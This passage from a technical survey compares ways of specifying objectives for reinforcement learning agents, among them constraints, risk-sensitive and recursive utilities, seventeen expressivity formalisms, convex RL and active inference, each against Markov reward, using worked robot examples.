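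To show that continuity fails, Bowling and colleagues use RR as the option that breaks the limit, but RR meets it. The argument works with LL instead. Let B be an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the limit with a main reward of 0. Then A is better than B, and B is better than LL. Any mixture of A and LL that gives LL a chance breaks the limit, so it is worse than B. A mixture that gives LL no chance is just A, which is better than B. So no mixture of A and LL is exactly as good as B.

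The failure of independence also makes the agent change its plans. Suppose a coin toss decides which situation the agent faces, and only RR is possible on tails. Before the toss, the agent plans to choose LL on heads, because the surplus from RR on tails keeps the average at 0. If the coin lands heads, LL breaks the limit by itself, so an agent that applies the limit again after the toss switches to A. Bowling and colleagues object that such goals can be inconsistent with the agent's "lived experience". To keep to its plan, the agent has to count a surplus it would have earned on tails. Its observations don't include that surplus, so it must also remember how much of the limit its original plan allowed it to use.

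### Why a constraint does not fold into one reward

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, observes that problems are often easiest to specify with several objectives, and argues against assuming that a designer can always fold the constraints into one reward. In the example of Bowling and colleagues, RR is the only single history that meets the limit, and its main reward is 0. Tossing a coin between RR and RL raises the expected main reward to ½, so the best policy has to be random.

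If the designer adds the second reward to the main one with weight w, LL and RL are worth 1 − w, LR is worth −w, and RR is worth w.

| Weight | Optimal histories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | LL and RL | Breaks the limit |
| Exactly ½ | LL, RL and RR, all worth ½ | The coin toss is optimal, but so is breaking the limit |
| Above ½ | RR | Meets the limit with a main reward of 0 |

No weight, and no other reward, can make the coin toss the only optimal policy, because a random policy is never uniquely optimal. A designer who has found the right weight must therefore still specify the coin toss separately.

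The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. Suppose a robot may start at a north or a south depot. Each has a shortcut with a 10% chance of damaging the parcel, and the overall chance of damage must not exceed 5%. Taking the shortcut gains 10 from the north depot and 2 from the south. If the robot always starts in the north, it should take the shortcut half the time. If it is equally likely to start at either depot, it should always take the shortcut from the north and never from the south. With an ordinary reward, the best action at the north depot would not depend on how often the robot started in the south.

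Ordinary dynamic programming therefore fails, since the right choice in one state depends on how much of the limit the agent uses in others. A linear program over occupancy measures can still find the best policy efficiently, including any randomisation it requires.

A constraint that allows no risk is closer to a strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this with an agent that must find a short path past a dangerous area. With either a risk limit of zero or a strict priority for safety, the agent avoids the area completely, whereas a looser limit allows it to cut across a corner. If every path crosses the area, no path meets a limit of zero, but the strict priority still selects the least dangerous one.

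### Risk aversion with and without independence

An agent can be averse to risk without violating any vNM axiom. Its utility only has to rise more slowly as its total reward grows. Take the utility

u(G) = 1 − 2^(−G),

where G is the undiscounted total. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, ½ and ¾. The agent prefers a total of 1 for certain to an even gamble between 0 and 2, which has an expected utility of only ⅜. Independence still holds, because the score of every lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities.

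This utility even has a Markov reward. If the agent earns r now and G′ later, then

u(r + G′) = (1 − 2^(−r)) + 2^(−r)u(G′).

So each transition with an original reward of r gets a new reward of 1 − 2^(−r) and a discount of 2^(−r). Two original rewards of 1 are then worth ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, which equals 1 − 2^(−2). If the original rewards are never negative, the discounts lie between 0 and 1, as temporal γ-indifference requires. Most other utility curves require the state to include the reward accumulated so far. Skalse and Abate's negative results about risk apply to Markov rewards with one fixed discount.

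Other criteria score the whole distribution of totals instead of averaging a utility. A common one is the mean minus λ times the variance. If λ is 3, certain totals of 2 and 0 score 2 and 0, but an even gamble between them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2. Independence requires the agent to prefer the gamble to a certain 0, since the gamble replaces a 50% chance of 0 with a 50% chance of 2, which the agent prefers to 0. The agent ranks the gamble lower, although its total is never below 0.

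More generally, a gamble that yields 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise scores 12p² − 10p. This is negative when 0 < p < 5/6, so the agent refuses the gamble even though it cannot lose by taking it. A smaller λ makes such refusals less common, but for any positive λ, the agent still refuses sufficiently small chances of winning any prize above 1/λ.

If the agent mixes two lotteries, with probability p for the first, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores minus

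λp(1 − p)(difference between their means)².

A variance-penalising agent therefore never gains by tossing a coin, unlike the constrained agent, which may have to.

Averaging the worst outcomes also breaks independence. Suppose an agent scores each lottery by the average of its worst half. A certain 1 scores 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 3 scores 0, so the agent prefers the certain 1. Now suppose the agent receives 10 half the time and otherwise faces the same choice. The certain 1 still scores 1, but the gamble now scores 1.5, because the worst half of the outcomes includes both the 0 and the 3.

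### What memory repairs in the variance example

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem in a variance example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference rather than independence. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. The table gives the results for λ = 3.

| Choice of the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
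| The opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | ¼ | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | ¼ | −0.25 |
| The same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward over the original states makes it the only optimum. Bowling and colleagues recommend adding the past to the state, which solves this problem. With the first reward in the state, the designer can give each total G the utility 7G − 3G², which is 0, 4 and 2 for totals of 0, 1 and 2. The four policies then have values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the correct order.

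The diagnosis is incomplete if the reward must also rank random policies. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose its second reward. Its total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives a mean of 1, a variance of ½ and a score of −0.5. The coin toss therefore ranks below both always taking 1 and always taking 0, whereas any expected sum of rewards would value it at the average of the two. Adding memory cannot remove this conflict, because the preferences violate independence as well as temporal γ-indifference.

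The utility 7G − 3G² also depends on the environment. If the agent can choose between certain totals of 1 and 2, the variance criterion favours 2, but the utility favours 1. The general formula is

(1 + 2λm)G − λG²,

where m is the mean of the best policy. It comes from writing the variance as the mean of G² minus the square of the mean, and replacing that square with its tangent at m. The square is never below its tangent, so this change cannot raise any policy's score, and the best policy keeps its score and stays best. In the original example m is 1. When totals of 1 and 2 are available for certain, m is 2 and the formula gives 13G − 3G², which correctly favours 2. A designer therefore has to know something about the solution before writing down the reward.

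Dynamic programming on the variance score itself gives the wrong answer. After a first reward of 1, the agent can choose between a certain total of 1 and a certain total of 2, and 2 has the higher score. Working backwards from the last step therefore leads to always taking 1, which scores 0.75 instead of 1. An agent that reconsiders its plan after a first reward of 1 also switches to taking 1.

### Recursive utility

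Economists can often keep dynamic programming by applying the attitude to risk one step at a time. Haskell traces this approach to Koopmans, who studied streams of consumption without risk, and to Kreps and Porteus, who extended it in 1978 to lotteries that are resolved at different dates. The utility of a plan has the form

U = W(c, M(U′)),

where c is what the agent consumes now and U′ is the uncertain utility of the rest of the plan. The risk aggregator M converts U′ into the certain utility that would be equally good. The time aggregator W then combines this number with present consumption. Together they replace the expected sum of rewards.

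If W adds a reward for c to a discounted future utility, and M takes the ordinary expectation, the result is the standard objective of reinforcement learning. Epstein–Zin preferences, which economists use widely, are more flexible:

W = ((1 − β)c^ρ + βv^ρ)^(1/ρ) and M = (E[U′^α])^(1/α),

where v is the value of M. The parameter ρ controls how willing the agent is to move consumption between dates, and α controls how much it dislikes risk. A discounted sum of utilities from consumption uses a single curve for both.

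Such an agent may care when it learns something, even if it can't act on the information. Suppose W adds consumption to future utility without discounting, and M averages the square roots of the possible utilities and squares the result. The agent will receive 9 tomorrow and either 16 or 0 the day after, depending on a fair coin flip. If it learns the result of the flip before tomorrow's payment, the rest of its plan is worth 25 or 9, and M gives ((5 + 3)/2)² = 16. If it learns the result only after that payment, the last payment is worth ((4 + 0)/2)² = 4, and the plan is worth 9 + 4 = 13. The agent would therefore pay up to 3 today to learn the result earlier.

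A utility that depends only on the payments cannot represent this preference, because both plans give the same lottery over payments. Recording the date of the news in the history doesn't help either. If the chance of receiving 16 is p, early news makes the plan worth (3 + 2p)², and late news makes it worth 9 + 16p². Expected utility would require a single rescaling that makes both formulas linear in p. Taking the square root makes the first linear but not the second. The agent satisfies independence for lotteries that are all resolved at the same date, but does not treat a lottery resolved in stages as equivalent to one resolved at once.

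### When dynamic programming still works

Haskell proves that preferences satisfying six axioms and a technical condition have this recursive form, with aggregators that may depend on the whole history. The axioms include completeness, transitivity, continuity and dynamic consistency, but not independence. The other two require that more current consumption be better if the future is equally good in every case, and that the level of current consumption not affect how the agent ranks risky futures with given utilities. The technical condition requires, among other things, that every risky future have an equally good certain one.

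The history can affect W, M or both. In one of Haskell's examples, the agent gets utility only from consumption above its habit, which is a running average of its past consumption. If the habit is 4 and the average gives equal weight to the old habit and the latest consumption, consuming 6 leaves 2 above the habit and raises the habit to 5. Consuming 6 again then leaves only 1. In another example, the agent loses confidence after a crash, which makes it more averse to uncertainty. W depends on the habit and M depends on the confidence, so the state must include both.

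If x is the current state, including this record of the past, dynamic programming calculates the best achievable utility J(x) by

J(x) = max W(x, c, M(x, J′)),

where the maximum is over the available levels of consumption c, and J′ is the best achievable utility from the next state. This works because a higher future utility never lowers W or M, so the agent can safely choose the best continuation in every branch. The variance penalty lacks this property. With λ = 3, raising one of two equally likely branches from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 0 to −2. It therefore cannot serve as M, even when the agent applies it one step at a time.

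Haskell's results cover a fixed number of periods and require the available choices to depend only on the enlarged state. They also assume that the agent's actions do not affect the probabilities with which the physical state changes, although they can affect the agent's habits and wealth. A theorem for reinforcement learning would have to allow actions to change those probabilities, as the robot's actions do when it crosses the road.

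## How seventeen ways of stating an objective compare

Reward machines, temporal logic, strict priorities and limits on averages can all express goals that a Markov reward cannot. Each of these formalisms, or ways of stating an objective, may be unable to express other goals. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen formalisms and determine, for every pair, whether one can express every objective that the other can.

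### What the comparison measures

An environment in this comparison has finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states, but no reward. Policies may randomise, but they depend only on the current state. Write Ord_X(E) for the set of policy orderings that formalism X can produce in environment E. Then X is at least as expressive as Y if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E.

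If this holds in both directions, X and Y are equally expressive. If it holds in neither, they are incomparable.

Subramani and colleagues compare whole orderings of policies, not just the optimal ones, because training often fails to find an optimal policy. An objective is therefore more useful if it also ranks the imperfect policies that training finds.

The definition lets a designer write a different specification for each environment, so X must be able to produce the ordering in each environment, but the same reward or formula doesn't have to work in all of them.

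### The seventeen formalisms

In the table, G is the discounted return, E[·] is the expectation over the trajectories ξ that a policy π produces, and f can be any function. J₁, …, Jₖ are the expected returns of k reward functions. A trajectory lottery is the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces. Formalisms in the same row are equally expressive.

| Formalism | How it ranks policies |
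|---|---|
| Markov reward | E[G] |
| Limit-average reward | Limit of the expected average reward per step |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | Probability that a formula is true of ξ |
| Reward machine | E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where the machine's memory selects the reward function Rₜ |
| Regularised RL | E[Σ γᵗ(R − αF(π(sₜ)))], where F depends on the action probabilities in the current state |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | f(E[G]) |
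| Inner nonlinear Markov reward; inner multi-objective RL; functions of the trajectory | E[f(G)]; E[f(G₁, …, Gₖ)]; E[f(ξ)] |
| Outer multi-objective RL; functions of the occupancy measure; functions of the trajectory lottery | f(J₁, …, Jₖ); f(occupancy measure); f(trajectory lottery) |
| Generalised outer multi-objective RL; orderings of occupancy measures; orderings of trajectory lotteries | Any complete ranking of the lists (J₁, …, Jₖ), of the occupancy measures or of the trajectory lotteries |
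| Functions of the policy | Any number for each policy |
| Policy orderings | Any complete ranking of policies |

Subramani and colleagues draw their results as a diagram, with arrows from more expressive formalisms to less expressive ones. Markov reward, limit-average reward and LTL are at the bottom and are incomparable with each other. Reward machines, regularised RL and outer nonlinear reward are each strictly more expressive than Markov reward, but not more expressive than limit-average reward or LTL.

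Functions of the trajectory are more expressive than reward machines, limit-average reward and LTL. Functions of the occupancy measure are more expressive than all of these, and also more expressive than regularised RL and outer nonlinear reward. Functions of the policy and orderings of occupancy measures are more expressive still, but each can express objectives that the other cannot. Policy orderings are the most expressive by definition.

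One surprising equivalence is that E[f(G)] is as expressive as E[f(ξ)], even though the return G is a single number and ξ is a whole trajectory. The proof gives every transition a different reward and makes γ so small that no two trajectories have the same return. With ten transitions, rewards from 0 to 9 and γ just below 1/10, the return encodes the transitions much as a decimal encodes its digits. A suitable f can then give each trajectory any score. The construction requires unlimited numerical precision and places no restriction on f, so Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence may mean little in practice.

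The equivalence between multi-objective RL and functions of the occupancy measure uses one reward function per transition. That function gives 1 for its transition and 0 for all others. The expected return of each function is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions needs 400 such functions.

### Tasks that separate them

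In the earlier example, a conveyor moves a robot between the dock and the garden, and Alice wants the bell to ring in exactly one place. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with the same structure and an equal chance of starting in either place. They ask for an ordering that ranks the two acceptable policies equally and above the two unacceptable ones.

No Markov reward produces this ordering. Regularised RL, which adds an extra term such as a bonus for acting randomly, can't produce it either. For a deterministic policy, the extra term only adds one fixed amount for ringing and another for keeping quiet, which an ordinary reward could also do.

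Outer nonlinear reward can produce the ordering. If γ is ½, the robot expects to spend one discounted step in each place. Ringing at the dock and keeping quiet in the garden each earn 1, while the other two choices each earn −1. The expected return is 2 if the robot rings only at the dock, −2 if it rings only in the garden, and 0 if it rings in both or neither. The absolute value is therefore 2 if the robot rings in exactly one place and 0 otherwise. A reward machine or an LTL formula can also produce the ordering, by comparing each choice with the previous one.

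Simpler environments separate the formalisms at the bottom of the diagram. Suppose two corridors lead to the same room, where the robot then stays forever. A Markov reward or an LTL formula can rank the north corridor higher, but a limit-average reward cannot, because the room determines the whole long-run average. Now suppose the robot has three buttons, and pressing them never changes its state. A Markov reward or a limit-average reward can rank the three policies that each press a single button forever. An LTL formula can't, because it is either true or false of each resulting trajectory, which divides them into at most two groups. But LTL and limit-average rewards can both produce the earlier ranking for the goal of never leaving the dock, which discounted rewards cannot.

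Outer nonlinear reward can express some objectives that functions of the trajectory cannot. Suppose a robot chooses once between a left and a right door. Alice wants it to choose left with probability at least ½, and does not care how far the probability exceeds that. Outer nonlinear reward can express this with a reward of 1 for going left and a function f that is 1 from ½ upwards and 0 below. A function of the trajectory would have to score left above right, because Alice prefers always going left to never going left. But then always going left would also score higher than tossing a coin, although Alice regards them as equal.

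Regularised RL can also order these policies in ways that no function of the trajectory can. Suppose both doors earn the same reward. If the extra term penalises randomness, always going left and always going right tie for best, and every mixture is worse. If it rewards randomness, tossing a fair coin is the only optimal policy. A function of the trajectory can't produce either ordering, because it always gives a mixture a score between those of the two doors, which here are equal.

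These examples depend on the robot choosing only once. If it returned to the doors forever, the long-run share of times it went left would almost certainly equal its probability of going left, and f could apply Alice's threshold to that share.

Alice's threshold violates independence, which would require a coin toss between a better and a worse door to rank strictly between them. Subramani and colleagues point out that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory lotteries that no function of the trajectory can represent must violate independence, as Alice's does, or continuity. They suggest that someone who accepts both axioms may have little to gain from the more expressive formalisms.

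### Five formalisms with different gaps

Regularised RL, outer nonlinear reward, reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward are all incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express an ordering that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues conclude that each can express orderings that none of the other four can, but their propositions only separate the formalisms in pairs, and a task that one formalism can express and a second cannot may still be expressible in a third. For example, regularised RL can express Alice's threshold for the two doors.

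Adding a threshold to the bell task gives a single ordering that only outer nonlinear reward can produce. Suppose Alice wants the robot's chances of ringing in the two places to differ by at least ½, and is otherwise indifferent. With the rewards above, the expected return is twice the difference between these chances, so f can be 1 when the absolute value of the expected return is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

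The other four formalisms fail:

- Regularised RL still cannot place the two acceptable deterministic policies above the two unacceptable ones.
- Reward machines and limit-average rewards give similar policies similar values in this environment, so their values cannot jump when the difference reaches ½.
- The probability of an LTL formula cannot jump there either, as long as the robot has some chance of ringing and some chance of keeping quiet in each place.

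### Rankings that no number can represent

Functions of the policy cannot produce every ordering, even though they can assign any number to each policy. A strict priority can be a counterexample. Suppose a robot first closes a gate with probability p, and then rings a bell with probability q. Alice prefers a higher p, however small the difference, and considers q only when the values of p are equal.

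Suppose a function J represented this ordering. For each p, J would give the policies with q between 0 and 1 values in the range from J(p, 0) to J(p, 1). The range for a larger p would lie entirely above the range for a smaller one, so the ranges would not overlap. Every range contains a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for each p between 0 and 1. This is impossible because there are uncountably many such p and only countably many fractions, so J cannot exist.

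The argument works only if policies can be random, because an environment has finitely many deterministic policies and numbers can represent any ranking of a finite set. It also requires perfect precision, since a robot that recorded p to ten decimal places would have only finitely many values to rank.

An ordering of occupancy measures can express Alice's strict priority, but it cannot distinguish the policies Return and Remain when the robot never reaches the garden, because they then behave identically. A function of the policy can give them different numbers, so each formalism can express something the other cannot.

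### When several objectives reduce to one reward

A designer often starts with a particular kind of objective and wants to know whether a Markov reward can replace it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) answer this question for three kinds of objective, counting a reward as a replacement only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the objective.

The first kind combines several Markov rewards that share a discount factor. One reward can replace them only if some weighted sum of them produces the required ordering. This result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but that theorem's assumptions cover all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Skalse and Abate's result needs only the lotteries that policies in one environment can produce, and it allows infinitely many trajectories.

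For example, suppose a robot can bring 4 sacks of food to either of two villages, and its owner judges policies by the expected amount that the worse-off village receives. Always supplying the same village scores 0. Choosing a village at random gives each an expected 2 sacks, so it scores 2. A weighted sum of the villages' expected amounts cannot rank the random policy above both fixed policies, because it values the random policy at their average.

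Skalse and Abate examine four common rules and find that a single reward can replace them only in special cases. The table lists those cases but omits objectives that give every policy the same value.

| Rule for ranking policies | When a Markov reward can replace it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority among objectives | Every objective ranks policies exactly as the top one does, or exactly in reverse |
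| Highest minimum across objectives | One objective is always the lowest, or all those that are ever lowest rank policies alike |
| Number of thresholds reached | Either every policy or no policy reaches each threshold |
| Best second objective once the first reaches a limit | Every policy reaches the limit, none does, or both objectives rank policies alike |

The second row includes an exception that Skalse and Abate overlook. If one objective is twice the other and their values can be positive or negative, neither is lower for every policy, but the two objectives and their minimum all rank policies in the same order.

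### When attitudes to risk reduce to one reward

A risk-averse agent might maximise the expectation of a curved function of the return, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least ½, no other Markov reward can have any such curved function as its own return. This is because, if two rewards rank all sequences of transitions in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

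Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among transitions with rewards of 0, ⅓ and 1, and γ is ½. Choosing ⅓ forever gives a return of ⅔. Alternating between 0 and 1, starting with 0, gives the same return, because ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔. Any other reward that ranks sequences in the same order must preserve this tie, so its middle value must also be one third of the way from the lowest to the highest.

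The theorem needs its condition on γ, a point Skalse and Abate leave open. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 3 and 9 give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 5 and 9, because both rank sequences by the first place where they differ. With either set, choosing the lowest reward for ever gives 0 and choosing the highest gives 10. But choosing the middle one for ever gives 3.3 with the first set and 5.6 with the second, so the returns differ by more than a change of scale and origin. In practice γ is usually at least 0.9, so the condition excludes few real applications.

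The theorem also covers sequences that cannot occur in a particular environment. If each state can be reached by only one route and all rewards stop at the end, a Markov reward can reproduce any function of the return, because the current state determines the total reward so far. The designer would have to know the environment in detail to write this reward, and the reward might fail in another environment.

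### When modal tasks reduce to one reward

Modal tasks, such as always remaining able to return to the start, depend on what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate formalise such a task as a reward that depends on the transition probabilities as well as the state and action. In any one environment those probabilities are fixed, so an ordinary reward can take the same values.

This may be impossible across environments. Suppose the robot at the dock earns 1 for going into the garden if it can come back, −1 if it cannot, and 0 for anything else. Going into the garden and staying there is then better than staying at the dock if the gate opens both ways, and worse if the gate opens only outwards. But each plan produces the same transitions with either gate, so an ordinary reward gives it the same value in both environments and must misrank the two plans in at least one.

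Skalse and Abate call a modal task "vacuous" if some ordinary reward reproduces it in all environments. Half of their theorem, that no ordinary reward does this for a non-vacuous task, is therefore true by definition. The gate example shows that some modal tasks are not vacuous.

### How the definition changes the result

Under the expressivity relation of Subramani and colleagues, Markov reward can express every modal task, because the relation allows a different reward for each environment. If the relation required one specification to work in every environment, Markov reward could not express modal tasks.

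The differences also shrink if only the optimal policy has to match. A Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, so it can make the robot ring only at the dock, which satisfies Alice. Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal in every state. Such a set must consist of all the policies, including random ones, that choose only from a list of allowed actions for each state. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, but regularised RL can.

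Miura's two-dimensional reward, with a minimum value in each dimension, can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones among the four deterministic policies in the bell task. It does not rank the policies within each group.

The diagram changes if policies can depend on the history. Consider two policies that both ring with probability ½ on the first step. After that, the first policy always does the opposite of what it did on the previous step, and the second repeats what it did. Both ring with probability ½ at every step, so they have the same occupancy measure. But in any two consecutive steps, the first policy rings exactly once, while the second rings twice or not at all. A reward machine that rewards switching therefore ranks the first policy higher, which no ordering of occupancy measures can do.

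Orderings of occupancy measures are near the top of the original diagram and reward machines are near the bottom, but with this larger set of policies, orderings of occupancy measures can no longer express everything that reward machines can. All the negative results still hold, because a formalism that cannot rank the simpler policies correctly cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them. Subramani and colleagues leave many of the other comparisons open.

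### Rewards that change during learning

Convex RL, which includes some methods for exploration and for imitating an expert, minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure. Subramani and colleagues identify it with the convex case of functions of the occupancy measure. Zahavy and colleagues showed in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) that a fixed Markov reward cannot, in general, express such goals, but an agent can pursue them with a sequence of rewards. They treat the problem as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other chooses a policy.

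Suppose a robot decides at each step whether to ring a bell, and the discount factor γ is ½. The expected discounted number of rings, m, lies between 0 and 2, and the owner wants to minimise (m − 0.8)². Ringing with probability 0.4 at each step makes m exactly 0.8. No fixed reward can make this policy the only optimum, and the same is true of any random policy.

Now let the reward for ringing change to 2 × (0.8 − the average m so far) after each round of training. In each round, the robot learns the best policy for the current reward.

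| Round | Reward for ringing | Best policy | m | Average m so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (arbitrary) | Always ring | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2.4 | Never ring | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.4 | Never ring | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.27 | Always ring | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.4 | Never ring | 0 | 0.8 |

Each round's policy is far from what the owner wants, but choosing one of the five at random gives the right value of m. The policy that rings with probability 0.4 has the same occupancy measure as this mixture.

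Each round is an ordinary reward problem, so standard algorithms can solve it. But each round's reward depends on the policies learned in earlier rounds, and no single reward expresses the owner's goal. Convexity also excludes goals such as the bell task, where averaging two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one.

### Another classification of goal languages

Abel and Ho also compare goal languages, in a table that lists the computational advantages of each, such as support for dynamic programming. They rate each language as either equal to Markov reward in expressivity or more expressive ("Markov+"). They rate as Markov+ average reward, temporal logic, reward-producing programs, and constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic goals.

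Two of these ratings differ from the results of Subramani and colleagues. Average reward is incomparable with Markov reward, as the two corridors show, so it is not more expressive in the formal sense. LTL is also incomparable with Markov reward, because it cannot rank the three buttons. But the work Abel and Ho cite for temporal logic is about reward machines, which are strictly more expressive than Markov reward. Both ratings agree with the results if "greater" only means that the language can express something Markov reward cannot. Abel and Ho do not formally define "greater", and they describe the table as non-exhaustive.

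Their ratings for dynamic programming also need qualifying. They list constrained goals as supporting it, although the right choice in one state can depend on how much of the limit the agent uses in others. They list lexicographic goals as not supporting it, although *Beyond Scalar Rewards* solves many of them by handling one priority at a time.

### Whether expressive formalisms are hard to optimise

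Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the seventeen formalisms is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Their proofs support the claim about expressivity, but the claim about optimisation is a suspicion. They did not assess ease of optimisation, and they list this as a limitation of their work.

The evidence is firmer for functions of the trajectory. These include every LTL formula, so an algorithm that learns all of them must learn goals such as "always stay at the dock". Yang, Littman and Carbin's theorem shows that no algorithm can learn such goals to the PAC-MDP standard. At the top of the diagram, even stating the objective can be impossible, since an arbitrary ranking of infinitely many policies has no finite description.

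But a designer needs to optimise only one objective, not every objective that a formalism allows. Convex RL shows that a highly expressive formalism can contain a large class of objectives that are manageable to optimise. Skalse and Abate suggest another approach for objectives of the form f(J₁, …, Jₖ), where each Jᵢ is an expected return. If f is differentiable, an algorithm can estimate how a small change in the policy would affect each Jᵢ, and adjust the policy to increase f. To maximise the lowest Jᵢ, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation.

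They also outline a method for modal tasks, in which the agent learns several values at once. An agent that must remain able to return to the start, for example, would learn how well it could get back from each state, and would receive little reward for entering states from which it could not. They have not tested either method, and improving a policy in small steps may lead to one that is only locally best.

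Comparing manageable versions of these formalisms might produce a different diagram. Subramani and colleagues propose repeating their comparison with limits on numerical precision, on the number of reward functions or on the choice of f. If f had to be strictly increasing, outer nonlinear reward would produce exactly the same orderings as Markov reward, because f would never change which of two expected returns is higher. If f only had to be continuous, it could still be the absolute value that solves the bell task, but not the threshold in the example of the two doors.

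## Active inference and general utility functions compared with reward

The formalisms in the last section all score or rank policies. Other frameworks start from different ideas of what an agent does, such as making the world match a preferred pattern, reducing uncertainty, or pursuing results it never observes. Some of them are reward maximisation in another notation, but others agree with it only under particular conditions.

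### Utility as a code length

Suppose the robot can end the day in the garden, at the dock or stuck in the gate, with utilities of 2, 1 and 1. We can turn these utilities into probabilities by setting

P(x) = 2^u(x) / (sum of 2^u over all outcomes),

which gives ½, ¼ and ¼. An efficient code describes an outcome of probability P(x) in −log₂ P(x) bits, so the garden takes one bit and the other outcomes take two. The number of bits is always 3 minus the utility. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe what happens.

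This translation preserves the agent's preferences over all lotteries in every environment with these outcomes. It assumes the code stays fixed while the agent changes the world, since otherwise the agent could shorten its descriptions by changing the code. P represents what the agent wants, which may be very different from what it expects. P is not unique, because doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but gives probabilities of ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

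The sum in the formula must also be finite. If the utility of n paperclips is n and there is no limit on n, the sum is infinite. We can still say that each extra paperclip shortens the code length by one bit, but no actual code has those lengths.

The expected number of bits is the sum of the entropy and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The KL divergence is the expected number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for P rather than for the distribution that the agent's plan produces. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

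| Plan | Expected utility | Expected bits | Entropy | Divergence from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden for certain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden ½, dock ¼, gate ¼ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

A utility maximiser prefers the plan that always ends in the garden, but an agent that minimises only the divergence prefers the random plan, because that plan matches P exactly. The two agents agree if every plan has the same entropy. We can arrange this by counting all random events as part of the outcome, whether or not they matter. For example, if the agent can decide something with either a coin or a die, the outcome would record both a coin toss and a die roll, whichever one the agent uses.

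### Expected free energy

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, models perception and action as kinds of statistical inference. The agent has a model of its environment, updates its beliefs about hidden states from its observations, and chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Its preferences take the form of a probability distribution P̃ over observations. In the common form given by Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the expected free energy of a plan is

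G = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(belief after o ‖ belief before o)],

where o is a future observation. The first expectation is low when the agent expects unlikely observations under P̃, so minimising G favours preferred outcomes. The second is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change.

If the agent will observe the state directly, the expected information gain equals the entropy of its prediction. G is then the expected number of bits minus this entropy, which is the divergence in the last column of the table. An active inference agent with these preferences would therefore choose the random plan. It ranks this lottery above every outcome the lottery could produce, which violates independence, so no utility function over the three outcomes can represent its preferences.

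The preferred distribution may depend on the agent's beliefs. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes a version in which the preferred distribution comes from the model the agent uses for prediction, averaged over the agent's own actions. A reward derived from that distribution would change whenever the agent revised its model.

### When active inference maximises reward

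*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward. The agent must know the transition probabilities and infer hidden states exactly. Its preferred distribution must be proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. The result holds in the limit as β goes to infinity, known as the zero-temperature limit.

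In the robot example, with powers of 2 instead of e, multiplying the utilities by β concentrates the preferred distribution more on the garden. Going to the garden for certain has a lower expected free energy than the random plan once β exceeds 3. But if the alternative plan reaches the garden 99% of the time and the dock 1%, β must exceed about 8.1. For any finite list of plans, a large enough β ranks them by expected reward and breaks ties in favour of less predictable futures. No single β is large enough for every environment, just as no single penalty can replace a strict priority.

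A designer also can't avoid the problem by starting with the limiting distribution, which gives probability 0 to every state except the best. Any plan with some chance of ending in another state would then have infinite expected free energy, so the agent could not distinguish a plan with a 99% chance of reaching the garden from one with a 50% chance.

Even in the limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, without accounting for the agent's ability to choose later actions after seeing what happened. Suppose one door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1, and the correct button differs between the rooms. A second door gives a certain reward of 0.6. Every fixed sequence that starts with the first door has an expected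 reward of 0.5, so in the limit the agent chooses the second door, although it could have earned 1 by taking the first and looking at the room before choosing a button.

A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. An agent that plans this way takes the uncertain door. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this version coincides with ordinary dynamic programming over any finite number of steps. When states are hidden, the proof still requires exact inference, but practical implementations generally approximate it.

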